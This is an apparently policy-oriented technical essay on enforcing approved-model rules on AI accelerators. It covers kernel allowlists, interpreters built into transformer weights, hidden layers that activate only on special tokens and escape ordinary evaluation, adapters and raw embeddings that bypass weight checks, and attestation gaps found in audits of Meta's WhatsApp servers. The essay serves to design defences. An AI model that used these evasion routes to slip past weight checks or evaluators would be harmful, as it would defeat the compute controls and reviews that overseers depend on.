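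Nobody needs millions of kernels at once. Zhang and Ali-Eldin found 7,690 compiled blocks of GPU code, totaling 1.9 GB, in an installed copy of vLLM 0.6.3, an older version. To run a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on one NVIDIA T4, the software needed about 3% of the blocks, or roughly 230. Most of the others were for different generations of GPU. When the researchers removed the unneeded blocks, the model's output didn't change. On an H100, the software needed 11%, or about 850 blocks.

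This is the best evidence I know of that an allowlist of kernels could be manageable. A company that serves one model on one kind of GPU could probably accept a list of several hundred blocks. That would be harder for a company that changes its models every month, because different models have few kernels in common.

Another complication is that some kernels are generated only when needed. NVIDIA offers a tool that takes the size and number format of a multiplication, predicts which few versions will run fastest, and generates only those. Triton, a popular Python-based language for kernels, normally compiles each kernel when a program first uses it, and makes separate versions for different number formats and settings. An authority can't have the hash of such a kernel on file unless it settles all these details first.

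It could approve the source code instead, but then it must also control the compiler, since the chip runs only the compiler's output. If it approves machine code, the compiler matters less, but it must add new entries for every new GPU generation, and a compiler update can change the hashes of kernels whose source hasn't changed.

### How quickly the code changes

A list of approved kernels would also go out of date quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), by one of vLLM's engineers, describes a new release every two weeks since November 2025. In June 2026, the project accepted 1,918 changes, about 64 a day. Not all changes affected kernels, but version 0.26.0, for example, included a new routing kernel for a DeepSeek model. Each release comes as 7 Python packages and 11 container images for different hardware and operating systems. At 26 releases a year, an authority would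 have to approve 468 packages and images from this one project, not counting emergency fixes.

Some code updates are emergency fixes. In May 2026, vLLM issued two within days of releasing version 0.20.0. One fixed a fault that broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model when an operator split it across several NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and the other fixed a fault that badly slowed DeepSeek V4 on another NVIDIA system. If approval had taken a month, operators would have had to go back to the previous version or live with the faults.

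Luu also describes a problem for anyone who plans to approve software by name and version. vLLM depends on other projects' libraries, including FlashInfer, which supplies kernels. When FlashInfer released a new version, vLLM's build picked it up automatically. Tests began to fail, and the developers didn't know at first that the code had changed. They now fix the exact version of every package, which an allowlist would also require. A careful project can evidently do this while releasing every two weeks, so the turnover makes approval laborious but not impossible.

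### Kernels written by AI

Until recently, a shortage of people who could write fast kernels limited the number of new ones. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes a system where AI agents write kernels, test them against a reference and revise them, sometimes over hundreds of attempts. It runs continuously at Meta and produces kernels for hundreds of models in production. Work that took an expert weeks now takes hours. By 2025, Meta had more than 8,000 kernels in Triton alone, written by both people and AI, and the number was growing fast.

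Meta wants so many kernels because a missing one can slow a model down or keep it from launching. Its advertising models use over 200 operations just to prepare their data. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to move that work to separate CPU servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish in under 100. An authority that allowed only kernels it had reviewed would cause the same problems.

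AI-written kernels have had more mixed results outside Meta. Yang and colleagues tested six coding agents on 30 operations from Alibaba's servers, weighting each operation by how much GPU time it took. The best agent reached only 10.7% of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used. In some of the apparent successes, the agents had called PyTorch's existing kernels instead of writing their own.

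But the same researchers then built a specialised agent that measures its kernels, consults a library of optimisation advice and restarts when it gets stuck. In a smaller test, it beat Alibaba's hand-tuned kernels on both of the attention operations they tried. Speed matters most in attention, because one attention operation alone made up 36% of the weighted GPU time. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, covers more than a dozen other systems with similar aims. I expect the supply of competent new kernels to keep growing, and a reviewer who reads them by hand to fall steadily further behind.

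For an operator who wants to run an unapproved model, though, AI-written kernels are a convenience and nothing more. Good kernels are already public.

### Who a weights-only rule constrains

A weights-only rule doesn't constrain an operator who can submit kernels. The fast public kernels multiply whatever matrices a program gives them, so an unapproved model with the same architecture as an approved one would run just as fast. The operator needs a runtime that doesn't cooperate with the check and, if the check inspects GPU memory, enough memory to hold a copy of the approved weights while the check runs. The evasion wastes no FLOPs. Moving the check into firmware or a guard processor doesn't change this unless it also controls which kernels may run.

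The rule can constrain people who can't submit kernels. Someone who sends prompts to a hosted model can't choose the code that runs, so a check in the host's runtime determines which models they can use there. But a customer who rents a whole GPU server from the same company can usually install any software, so a list of approved weights would do little to limit them unless the company stopped renting out bare machines or restricted what code it accepts.

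## Running other programs through an approved model

Suppose a chip enforces a stricter rule that requires the weights and all the code, from the firmware to the kernels, to be on an allowlist. The operator still chooses the model's input, and in ordinary software, input can itself be a program. A web browser's code is fixed, but it contains an interpreter that runs whatever script a page contains. A spreadsheet program likewise interprets whatever formulas someone types into it. If a language model can also act as an interpreter, an operator could write a forbidden program into a prompt, and the chip would still pass every check on its weights and code.

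Researchers have shown several times that language models can run other programs. The amount of computation this wastes is what matters to a regulator. The overhead ranges from a factor of about four to a factor of many billions, depending mostly on whether someone made the weights for this purpose.

### Why the loop matters

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. Anything that can imitate a universal machine can therefore run any program, given enough time and memory.

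A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't run arbitrary programs in a single pass, because it has a fixed number of layers. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single pass can't even determine whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd number of 1s. Generating text removes this limit, because the model runs again for every new token. The text serves as memory, and the loop can continue for as many steps as the operator chooses to run.

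### Weights constructed by hand

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) calculated, without any training, the weights a transformer with at most 13 layers needs to run programs. In one version, the machine has a single instruction, which takes three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B, stores the result at B, and jumps to instruction C if the result is zero or less. Any program can be built from this instruction. To add 3 to 5, for example, a program subtracts 3 from a cell holding 0 to get −3, then subtracts −3 from 5 to get 8.

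The input contains the program, its memory and a scratchpad. On each pass, the attention layers find the current instruction and copy the numbers it needs to the scratchpad. Other layers subtract them, write back the result and select the next instruction. The whole output then becomes the next input. A longer program needs a longer input but no extra layers, and the weights stay the same.

In a more general version, each instruction can apply a function from a fixed list, which may include matrix multiplication. The researchers used this version for linear algebra and backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change a network's weights during training. The transformer could therefore train another network held in its input without changing its own weights, so it would pass a weight check throughout.

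An ordinary runtime couldn't run this design. The design takes vectors as input instead of tokens, and each pass feeds all of them into the next, whereas an ordinary runtime keeps only one token from each pass. *Loom* (2026) describes a later machine that also keeps its program in a block of numbers outside the weights.

Qiu and colleagues' design is closer to ordinary prompting. They constructed one transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt lists instructions for a machine with two tapes, such as "move left on tape A", "write 1 on tape B", or "jump to instruction 7 if this cell contains 0". The transformer writes a record of each step and reconstructs the state of the tapes from that record. For a program that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the number of tokens is at most proportional to t log t. The proof assumes exact arithmetic on numbers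 that need more digits as the run gets longer, but AI accelerators do most of their arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) compares eight earlier constructions of this kind. All but one need either the precision or the context to grow with the length of the run. The paper's own construction uses fixed precision and a context only one token longer than the simulated machine's memory. If that memory has s cells on k tapes, and the transformer has K attention heads in total, each simulated step takes a number of tokens proportional to s^(6k/K). With two tapes and 6,000 heads, this factor is at most 2 for any memory up to 2^500 cells. The factor counts tokens, not FLOPs, and each token requires a full pass through the model to complete a fraction of one Turing machine step.

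The AI company Percepta has built a transformer that is closer to a usable computer. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C and many other languages can compile to (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). A prompt to add 3 and 5 contains two instructions that put the numbers on a stack, one that adds them and one that outputs the result. The transformer then writes 3, 5 and 8, along with tokens that track the stack, and then the output and a halt token. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. The system has solved a famously hard Sudoku this way in under three minutes.

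Percepta's model generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on a CPU. This speed depends on an unusual form of attention. A transformer normally compares each new token with every earlier one, so a run of a million tokens needs about 500 billion comparisons per attention head. Percepta's heads use vectors with only two numbers. To store a value at address j, a head gives it the key (2j, −j²), and to look up address i, it uses the query (i, 1). (The post leaves out the minus sign.) Their dot product is 2ij − j², which is largest when j = i. For example, when the head looks up address 3, the keys for addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Because the keys are points on a plane, known geometric methods can find the best match among a million of them in about 20 steps instead of a million.

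If an authority approved these weights but required a standard runtime, long programs would lose most of their speed. Even the fast method, at 30,000 tokens a second, guarantees only 6,000 instructions a second. The CPU underneath could run the same program directly at billions of instructions a second.

Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, avoided most of this waste by having the outer model do matrix arithmetic directly. In one pass, their construction, TINT, runs a 125-million-weight inner model on some training text, computes approximate corrections to its weights, applies them, and uses the corrected model to predict new text. TINT does this with fewer than 2 billion weights, whereas earlier constructions would have needed trillions.

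The inner model's weights enter TINT as extra vectors placed before the text. TINT multiplies a matrix by a vector using attention, which already multiplies pairs of vectors. One vector in the pair holds rows of the inner model's matrix, and the other holds the inner model's data. Each extra vector holds four rows, so a matrix with 768 rows needs 192 extra vectors.

TINT reduces computation by skipping some of the corrections in attention layers and approximating others. This seems to do little harm. With 32 examples for each of seven classification tasks, the inner model scored 50.5% on average without training, 74.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.4% after training inside TINT. But the researchers never simulated more than three training steps, because each additional step requires more layers. The corrected weights also exist only as intermediate results during the pass, so a long training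 run would need some way to carry them over to the next pass.

### Weights trained to run programs

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 59.5-million-weight transformer to act as an interpreter for MicroPy, a small programming language they designed. They generated random MicroPy programs and trained the model to predict each step of their execution. They tested it on programs written by people, including binary addition, binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. Every token it produced was correct on the runs that fitted in its 4,096-token context. The longest run had 7,552 steps, about 60 times the limit for the training programs.

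A run of that length fits because separate software edits the text between steps, deleting the working and keeping the result each time part of a calculation finishes. An approved runtime might not include this software, but the operator could edit the text on another computer and send it back as a new prompt.

This interpreter would be slow at AI work because MicroPy has no built-in arithmetic, so even adding two numbers means going through their bits. It still matters to an approver, because it shows that anyone who can train a small model can make an interpreter. Based on the number of weights and training tokens, training took roughly 1.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, or about two days on an ideal chip that performs 10^15 FLOPs a second. The resulting file has the usual architecture and ordinary trained weights, without the oddities that might reveal weights constructed by hand.

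### Ordinary weights

An operator who can use only well-known released models has to find an interpreter in weights that nobody designed to contain one. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that one exists in a version of Meta's Llama 4. The proof uses a Lag system, a type of simple computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963.

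A Lag system's memory is a string of symbols. At each step, the system looks at the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the symbol or symbols given by the rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. This is enough to move a marker around in memory, as a Turing machine moves its head. Take the string

a b c* d,

where the star is the marker. The rule is to copy the first symbol to the end, with a star if the second symbol has one and without a star otherwise. The next three strings are

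b c* d a

c* d a b*

d a b* c.

The string has rotated, and the star has moved one place to the left, from c to b.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Take a known universal Turing machine, in this case one with 15 states and 2 symbols.
2. Translate it into a Lag system. The result has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. All but 14 of the rules add one symbol, and those 14 add two, which lets the memory grow.
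3. Represent each symbol by a pair of tokens, and list all the rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each request.
4. Give the model each of the 1,857 possible pairs of symbols, always taking the most likely next token so that nothing is random. Check that it answers with the right symbol or symbols and then a halt symbol.
5. Since each step depends only on the first two symbols, a model that handles every pair correctly will also carry out every step of every program correctly.

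Llama 4 passed all 1,857 checks after an automated search repeatedly revised the prompt based on the rules the model got wrong. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had done the same for a Gemini model with 2,027 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues switched to Llama 4 because anyone can download it and repeat the checks.

However, the model needs a separate program to store the string, send the first two symbols to the model with the system prompt, remove the halt symbol from the reply, add the rest to the end of the string and move on by one symbol. To run arbitrary programs, this outside program also needs unlimited storage, because the string can grow far beyond the model's context. It is only a few lines long and could run on a laptop that sends requests to an approved server, where each request would look like a short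 question with a short answer. But the operator gains nothing by asking the model, because the laptop could look up the 1,857 rules itself, millions of times a second.

Lewandowski and colleagues also found that networks with random, untrained weights can follow all the rules. They trained an encoder and a decoder to translate the symbols into and out of a form that suited each network, so the encoder and decoder may do some of the computation. They tested three architectures, with 30 random starts for each, and every network with a width of 64 succeeded. An authority therefore can't use universality to decide which models to refuse, because it would have to refuse nearly all of them, and must instead consider how fast the interpreter is.

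### The cost with ordinary weights

A language model performs about two FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition, for each weight it uses on a token. Llama 4 uses 17 billion of its weights for each token, so each token takes about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOPs. Applying a rule takes at least four tokens, two for the new symbol and two for the halt symbol, for a total of at least about 1.36 × 10^11 FLOPs.

Compare this with a fairly small job that a rule might forbid, fully fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, so the total is

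6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOPs.

An ideal chip that performs 10^15 FLOPs a second would finish in 480 seconds, or eight minutes.

Half of 4.8 × 10^17 is 2.4 × 10^17 multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Suppose that Llama 4, acting as a universal machine, could do a multiply-add with just one rule. The job would then take

(2.4 × 10^17) × (1.36 × 10^11) ≈ 3.3 × 10^28 FLOPs,

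which would keep the same chip busy for about a million years. A site with 10,000 such chips would need a century to do eight minutes' work.

The calculation makes several assumptions in the evader's favour. It ignores the computation needed for reading the prompt and for attention over it, and assumes that the model never makes a mistake and that the chip always runs at full speed. Running at full speed would require processing thousands of separate strings at once, because each rule can be applied only after the one before it.

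One rule per multiply-add is by far the most generous assumption. In the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, moving the marker one place to the left in a string of n symbols takes n − 1 rules, as in the example above. Moving it one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1, because the marker can't go backwards and a series of signals has to circle the string instead. For a string of 1,000 symbols, one move to the right takes about a billion rules. The 8-billion-weight model alone takes up 1.28 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits per weight, and with a string that long, one move to the right would take about 2 × 10^33 rules.

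An operator could skip the universal machine and simply ask the model to multiply numbers, which current models can often do. This doesn't help much. A token costs two FLOPs per weight in use and a multiply-add costs two FLOPs, so

slowdown = weights used per token × tokens per multiply-add.

Even if Llama 4 gave a correct answer in one token every time, programs would still run 17 billion times slower, so the eight-minute job would take about 260,000 years. A smaller model would be proportionally faster but would make more mistakes.

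With ordinary weights and text inputs, an operator can't turn an approved model into a useful general-purpose computer. The operator can still ask the model to do something harmful, which requires no interpreter and wastes no computation. Whoever assesses the model's safety has to address this risk before approving the weights.

### The cost with purpose-built weights

Purpose-built weights reduce the slowdown in two ways. The model can be tiny, so each token takes little compute, or each instruction can do a lot of work.

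Percepta's transformer is tiny, and the code in the post implies about 64,000 weights, not counting those for the vocabulary. If each multiply-add takes one instruction and each instruction takes five tokens, the slowdown is about 320,000 times. Putting the same interpreter in a full-sized language model makes it much slower. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) discusses QwenPU, a processor that another project built into extra layers of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. QwenPU ran a story-writing model with 260,000 weights, and needed about 53,000 Qwen tokens to produce each token of the story. Even without counting the extra layers, that is about 800 million times as much arithmetic as running the story model directly.

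TINT does far more in each pass. A pass takes up to 4 × 10^9 FLOPs per token. Training the 125-million-weight model directly and then running it would take about 10^9 FLOPs per token, at six per weight for training and two for running. The slowdown is therefore about fourfold, plus the time needed to process the extra vectors, which could be considerable if the text is short.

| Method | Approximate slowdown | Time for the eight-minute job on one ideal chip |
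|---|---|---|
| TINT, if it could be scaled up | At least 4 | At least half an hour |
| Percepta's transformer | 320,000 | 5 years |
| QwenPU | 800 million | 12,000 years |
| Llama 4 as a universal machine | At least 68 billion | At least 1 million years |

These times are rough, and the first is hypothetical, since a version of TINT for an 8-billion-weight model would need about 128 billion weights. Still, the differences are large enough to guide a rule. In Gloria Z's example of a site with 10,000 GPUs and a limit of 10^24 FLOPs, the whole site could reach the limit in a little over a day. That would take less than five days with a slowdown of four, and about a thousand years with a slowdown of 320,000. An interpreter that multiplies whole matrices supplied by the operator could defeat a limit on large training runs completely, while one that handles one number at a time is no threat to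 it.

### What an approver has to look for

An authority that accepts models from anyone must check whether each one contains an interpreter and how much useful arithmetic the interpreter performs per pass. These checks are less urgent if the authority approves only models from a few trusted developers, but one of those developers could still easily use an interpreter to evade the rule.

Testing a model by talking to it probably won't show whether it can run other programs. Chawla and Dhiman put a small story-writing model inside Qwen3.5-0.8B by converting its calculations into 40 extra layers. These layers output exactly zero on ordinary text. They become active only when the input includes some of the 8,192 tokens the researchers added to the vocabulary, and the original layers then stop contributing to the output. An evaluator who used only ordinary text would test just the original model,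 but the authority's approval would cover both models because they are in the same file. Unlike QwenPU, this design needs only one pass for each character of the story, because the inner model is built in instead of being supplied as a program.

In this case, a reviewer who compared the combined model's file with the original would notice the difference at once. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers and would take up about 1.6 GB at 16 bits per weight, whereas the combined model has 64 layers and takes up 18.1 GB. The inner model has only 5.7 million nonzero weights and predicts text less well than the story model that QwenPU ran.

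Smaller additions are possible. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added circuits for exact arithmetic to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without any training. The circuits used at most 2.4 million nonzero weights, under 0.06% of the total. The altered models scored 99% and 100% on six-digit problems and kept their language ability. The circuits did not activate in any of 11,134 tests on unrelated material.

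These circuits can only add, subtract and multiply numbers of a limited size, so they aren't an interpreter. But they show that changing a small part of a model can give it a precise new function that ordinary tests miss. Sah had to make the models wider to fit the circuits, because clearing space within the original width either spoiled the arithmetic or damaged the model's language ability. A reviewer should therefore look first for unusual dimensions, extra layers and unexplained tokens in the vocabulary.

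A reviewer also needs to distinguish an interpreter from a fixed program. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes a way to write a program into a transformer's weights, with a separate group of attention heads for each line. Someone who receives such a model can change the program's data but not its instructions. The authority would have to find out what that one program does. This is easier than anticipating every program an interpreter might run, unless the fixed program is itself an interpreter.

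None of this would reliably catch a trained interpreter like Xu and colleagues'. A large developer could mix program runs into its training data, and the finished model would have normal dimensions. Asking for the training data and records would help, though a dishonest developer could leave things out. Limiting what the operator can feed into the model is more practical, because a fast interpreter needs a large supply of numbers to work on.

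### What counts as an input

Text can supply an interpreter with relatively few numbers. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. A context of 131,072 tokens therefore carries at most about 2.2 million bits, enough for 139,264 numbers of 16 bits each. QwenPU's 260,000-weight story model would just fit at 8 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would fill more than 57,000 such contexts, and the interpreter would need most of those weights again for every token the inner model produced. Even with a context ten times as long, a purpose-built interpreter could receive only a tiny fraction of those weights at once.

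A prompt can hold far more data as raw vectors than as tokens. Suppose the runtime accepts embeddings, as vLLM does, and each one contains 8,192 numbers. A context of 131,072 embeddings then holds about 1.07 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 2.1 GB of unapproved data in a single prompt, nearly 8,000 times as much as with tokens. TINT also takes in extra vectors at each layer.

Raw vectors also give the operator more control over an ordinary model. To make the earlier toy layer W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]] output (2, 7), an operator can solve two equations and supply (1, 2). With tokens, the operator can choose only from the fixed list of vectors that the approved model assigns to its vocabulary. Attention then multiplies such outputs by one another, so an operator who controls both can use the chip to multiply numbers of their choice. In a real model, other steps rescale and mix the vectors,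 which would make this awkward beyond the first layer. But the million-year estimate assumed text input, so an authority could not rely on it for a chip that accepts raw vectors.

The simplest solution is for the runtime to accept only text or token numbers and look up the embeddings itself. This would inconvenience some legitimate users. Many models also accept images and audio, which an approved encoder turns into vectors. The operator has more freedom with a picture than with text, though less than with raw vectors. An authority could allow pictures but limit their number and size. It should also restrict outputs, since an operator using the chip for arithmetic needs to get the results back. A runtime that returns only tokens outputs at most 17 bits per pass, compared with thousands of numbers if it returns the model's internal vectors.

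Adapters cause a worse problem, because they change the computation without any interpreter. An adapter adds a correction to an approved matrix. The correction is normally the product of two thin matrices, which keeps it small, but if the runtime sets no limit on their size, it can be any matrix at all. To turn W into the unapproved layer V = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], the operator supplies

V − W = [[−1, 2], [−1, −2]].

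The chip loads the approved W, adds the correction, and runs V at full speed. Limiting the adapter's size prevents an exact replacement but still allows large changes in behaviour, as the hotel-booking adapter in Li and colleagues' experiment showed.

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a system that uses this flexibility deliberately. A fixed model with 0.6 billion weights interprets small files called neural binaries, each of which makes it do a different task. On the researchers' benchmark, the system matched prompting a model with 32 billion weights while using about a fiftieth of the memory. This is a sensible way to run specialised AI on a laptop, but if the allowlist covered only the interpreter, the authority would know very little about what the system did. The authority therefore has to approve adapters and neural binaries as well as weights, in combination with the model they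 modify.

Tool calls make all the methods above unnecessary. Many runtimes let a model write code, pause while separate software runs it, and then continue with the result. An operator can ask the model to write a program or copy one from the prompt. If the software includes a conventional interpreter such as Python's, the program runs at its normal speed, whatever the model's weights. If it runs on a CPU, this may not matter to a rule about AI chips, since the operator probably has other CPUs. But if the tool can access the accelerator, the operator can use it to run any kernel the chip will accept, including the approved matrix multiplication kernels on unapproved weights. A rule that allows tools should require them to run on machines with no access to the accelerator.

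## Approving the whole software stack

An operator can get very little useful computation from an approved model through text prompts, provided that the rest of the software stack is approved too. This requires an authority to have a list of all the software that can affect what the accelerator does, and hardware that blocks any software not on the list.

### What goes on the list

A server starts its software in layers. According to Gloria Z, read-only code in the CPU starts the firmware, which sets up the memory and loads a bootloader. The bootloader then loads the operating-system kernel, which runs ordinary programs. Each layer controls the ones that start after it, so one unapproved layer can undo the approval of every later one. For example, an altered operating system could show a weight checker the approved file and give the runtime a different one.

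| Layer | Who supplies or signs it now | How often it changes | What the operator gains if the list omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | CPU and server makers | A few times a year | Control over everything that starts later |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | With driver releases | Old signed versions with known flaws |
| Driver | NVIDIA, though the operator installs it | Several times a year | The ability to load any kernel |
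| Operating system | A Linux distributor or the operator | As often as weekly | Control of the driver, the runtime and their files |
| Runtime and libraries | Open-source projects | Every two weeks for vLLM | A runtime that skips the weight check |
| Kernels | Library developers, or a compiler on the server | With the runtime, compiler or GPU generation | Unapproved models at full speed |
| Settings and launch arguments | The operator | At any time | Approved code in a mode nobody reviewed |
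| Weights | The model's developer | Every few months | Any model the runtime can load |

The entry for weights should include the model's configuration and tokeniser files, since these determine how the runtime uses the numbers.

Today, NVIDIA signs all of the firmware on its GPUs, and the chip verifies it before running it, but kernels need no signature from NVIDIA. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes the firmware checks and concludes that only software approved by NVIDIA can run on the GPU, which is true of firmware but not of kernels.

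### The list for one server

Meta's system offers the best public basis for a worked example. It runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, on servers whose contents Meta's own staff are not supposed to be able to read. The servers that run the models have an AMD CPU, NVIDIA H100 GPUs, Linux and vLLM, and they load weights in the Safetensors format. For one such server with one model, the list would look roughly like this:

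1. Minimum versions of the CPU's security firmware and microcode, which come from AMD.
2. Permitted versions of the GPU firmware, with reference values from NVIDIA.
3. A base image, containing the boot firmware of the virtual machine, the operating-system kernel and its launch arguments, the GPU driver, and the program that loads everything else.
4. A container, which packages vLLM with its libraries and settings.
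5. A cache of compiled kernels for the runtime.
6. The model.
7. A revocation list of approvals that Meta has withdrawn.

The seven entries fit on a page, but they can cover a lot of software, because a hash is the same length however much it covers. The Linux source code has about 40 million lines, most of them in drivers that a minimal server leaves out. Someone still has to review the remaining code or decide to trust it.

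The entries also change at different rates. Meta releases a new base image every week, and each one expires within weeks. Model approvals last months. Meta publishes the revocation list every three hours, and each copy is valid for a day. If the container and the kernel cache followed vLLM's two-week cycle, the base image, container and cache together would need 52 + 26 + 26 = 104 approvals a year. An authority that took two months over each approval would be approving base images that had already expired.

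Meta builds the base image and the container separately, so reviewers can concentrate on whichever has changed. But the parts can then run together in combinations nobody has tested. If four base images, three containers and two versions of GPU firmware are valid at once, the authority has reviewed nine items but permitted 24 combinations.

A more basic limitation for an approved-weight rule is that the list controls which software may handle WhatsApp users' messages, but not what else the GPU may do. During start-up, the virtual machine checks the GPU and shuts down if the firmware is wrong. This process does not make the GPU check the virtual machine, so an operator could move the GPU to a server with no list. To enforce the rule, the GPU or a guard processor would have to refuse to work until the host had shown what software it was running.

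### Secure boot and measured boot

A machine can respond to unapproved software in two ways. With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next one and stops if the signature is invalid. With measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, adds the hash to a protected register, and then starts it regardless of the hash.

Software can extend the register but cannot overwrite it. At each stage, with H as the hash function,

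new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage).

Suppose the register starts at 0 and the server loads firmware F and then operating-system kernel K. The final value is H(H(0, hash of F), hash of K). If the operator replaces K with an altered version, the firmware records the altered version's hash before starting it, so the final value is different. The altered version can add more hashes, but it cannot practically reach the expected value.

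The altered server still works, however, and the record affects the operator only if someone else sees it and withholds something. In WhatsApp's case, the phone withholds the messages. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the app refuses to connect to servers that show signs of tampering. In systems that protect a model from theft, such as those in *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a key service withholds the decryption key for the weights. An operator who already has chips and an unapproved model needs neither the messages nor the key, so measured boot alone does not restrain them.

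A licence could change this. Under the CNAS proposal, chips would stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed. The authority could give licences only to machines whose measurements were on its approved list, and it could update that list without changing the chips. But a long outage of the licensing service would stop approved work everywhere.

Secure boot restrains people directly, but on most PCs and servers it is meant to stop malware, and the owner can switch it off or add their own keys. Enforcing a rule against the owner requires keys the owner can't change. On ordinary servers, secure boot also checks little beyond the operating-system kernel and its drivers, so applications need a separate check. A valid signature doesn't expire by itself, so the chip also needs rollback protection to reject outdated signed software.

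Meta's design combines the two methods. The CPU measures the base image without checking whether it is approved, and the base image then blocks any container, model or GPU firmware that doesn't match. An engineer at Meta could therefore start an altered base image, but phones would not send it any messages.

### Settings and changes after launch

A list that correctly names every program can still be incomplete, because programs read settings that can change what they do. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined the WhatsApp system for a month in early 2025, before its launch. In their report, Hess and colleagues described 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, and several of the worst involved data that the measurements left out.

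In one case, each server loaded a disk of configuration files after the CPU had taken its measurement. Some of those files set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. A Meta employee with access to the host could have used one to make the server load extra code without invalidating the attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed this by limiting the characters a variable can contain and blocking variables known to be dangerous. Allowing only listed variables would be safer against a hostile operator, because a blocklist fails once someone finds a dangerous variable that isn't on it.

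The measurements also omitted the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A false table could list a nonexistent device and give it access to the server's memory. These tables are easy to leave off a software allowlist because they describe hardware, but the operating system acts on them as it would on a program. Meta now checks them during start-up.

Other findings concerned the checks themselves:

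- When a model or prompt file failed its check, the server logged an error and started anyway.
- Phones accepted log entries from test logs that nobody monitored.
- Approvals never expired, so an old image with a known flaw stayed acceptable.
- The servers loaded models from the older kind of file that can contain code, instead of from Safetensors.
- Servers with GPUs did not verify the GPU's attestation at all.

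Meta has since addressed all of these. The silent failure is the most instructive for a regulator because the check passed whenever the files were correct, so normal operation would never have exposed it. The consultants found the failure by deliberately changing a file, and they recommended running such tests routinely.

Another problem resembles the earlier example of a weight hash that ignores layout. When Meta hashed a folder of prompts or weights, it included the files' contents but not their names. If the folder held one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones, someone could rename the files so that the server used the wrong prompt, and the folder's hash would stay the same. The audit's summary lists this problem as fixed, but its detailed entry lists it as unresolved and includes Meta's reply that these folders contain nothing the server would run as code. Meta fully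 fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight that the consultants had rated low severity or informational.

A second firm, NCC Group, audited the system. It found unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised host could have extracted data, as heise online's *Writing Help* reported.

Apple has had a similar problem. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, describes a flaw in Apple's AI servers that could leak sensitive information, and its fix. Wondrasek (2026), in *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, adds that the flaw affected the first ordinary program to run at start-up, and that Apple's attestation didn't cover the writable configuration files this program handled. The official record doesn't mention attestation, so that detail, which would fit the pattern at Meta, rests on a consultancy's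 blog post.

An authority can't ban all settings, because many are harmless and some are essential. vLLM has options that determine whether it accepts raw embeddings, whether users can add adapters, and whether a model's package can supply its own Python code. Any of these could undo a limit on inputs or code. Large online services also use feature flags, which switch installed code on or off without a new release. With 30 on-off flags there are 2^30, or about a billion, possible configurations, far too many to hash and approve one at a time. The authority would instead have to approve rules that set fixed values for the settings that matter, allow a range for the others, and make the server refuse any setting the rules don't mention.

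Settings can also change while a server is running. Meta loads each container once, at start-up, and has to restart the virtual machine to load another version. It keeps one channel open for files that need refreshing, such as the revocation list, and checks each file that arrives. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks revisions to companies' documents, Apple's current security guide has a section on properties that Apple can change during a session and an appendix on the services that use them. An approver would have to review every entry in that appendix.

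### Interpreters and compilers on the list

Much of vLLM is written in Python, so the list for a vLLM server has to include the Python interpreter. Unless the list also restricts which scripts the interpreter can run, approving the interpreter in effect approves every program written in Python. A command shell, which administrators use to type instructions to a server, causes the same problem.

A container like Meta's addresses part of this problem by hashing the scripts along with the interpreter. But Python can also execute text it receives while running, so a single function that passes outside text to the interpreter can let unapproved code run. Removing the interpreter is a more thorough solution. For its AI servers, Apple wrote a new machine-learning stack in Swift, which developers compile before release.

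Compilers on the server, such as Triton or the one in NVIDIA's driver, are just as much of a problem. If an approved compiler accepts any source code and the GPU accepts whatever the compiler produces, a list of approved kernels doesn't limit what the GPU can run.

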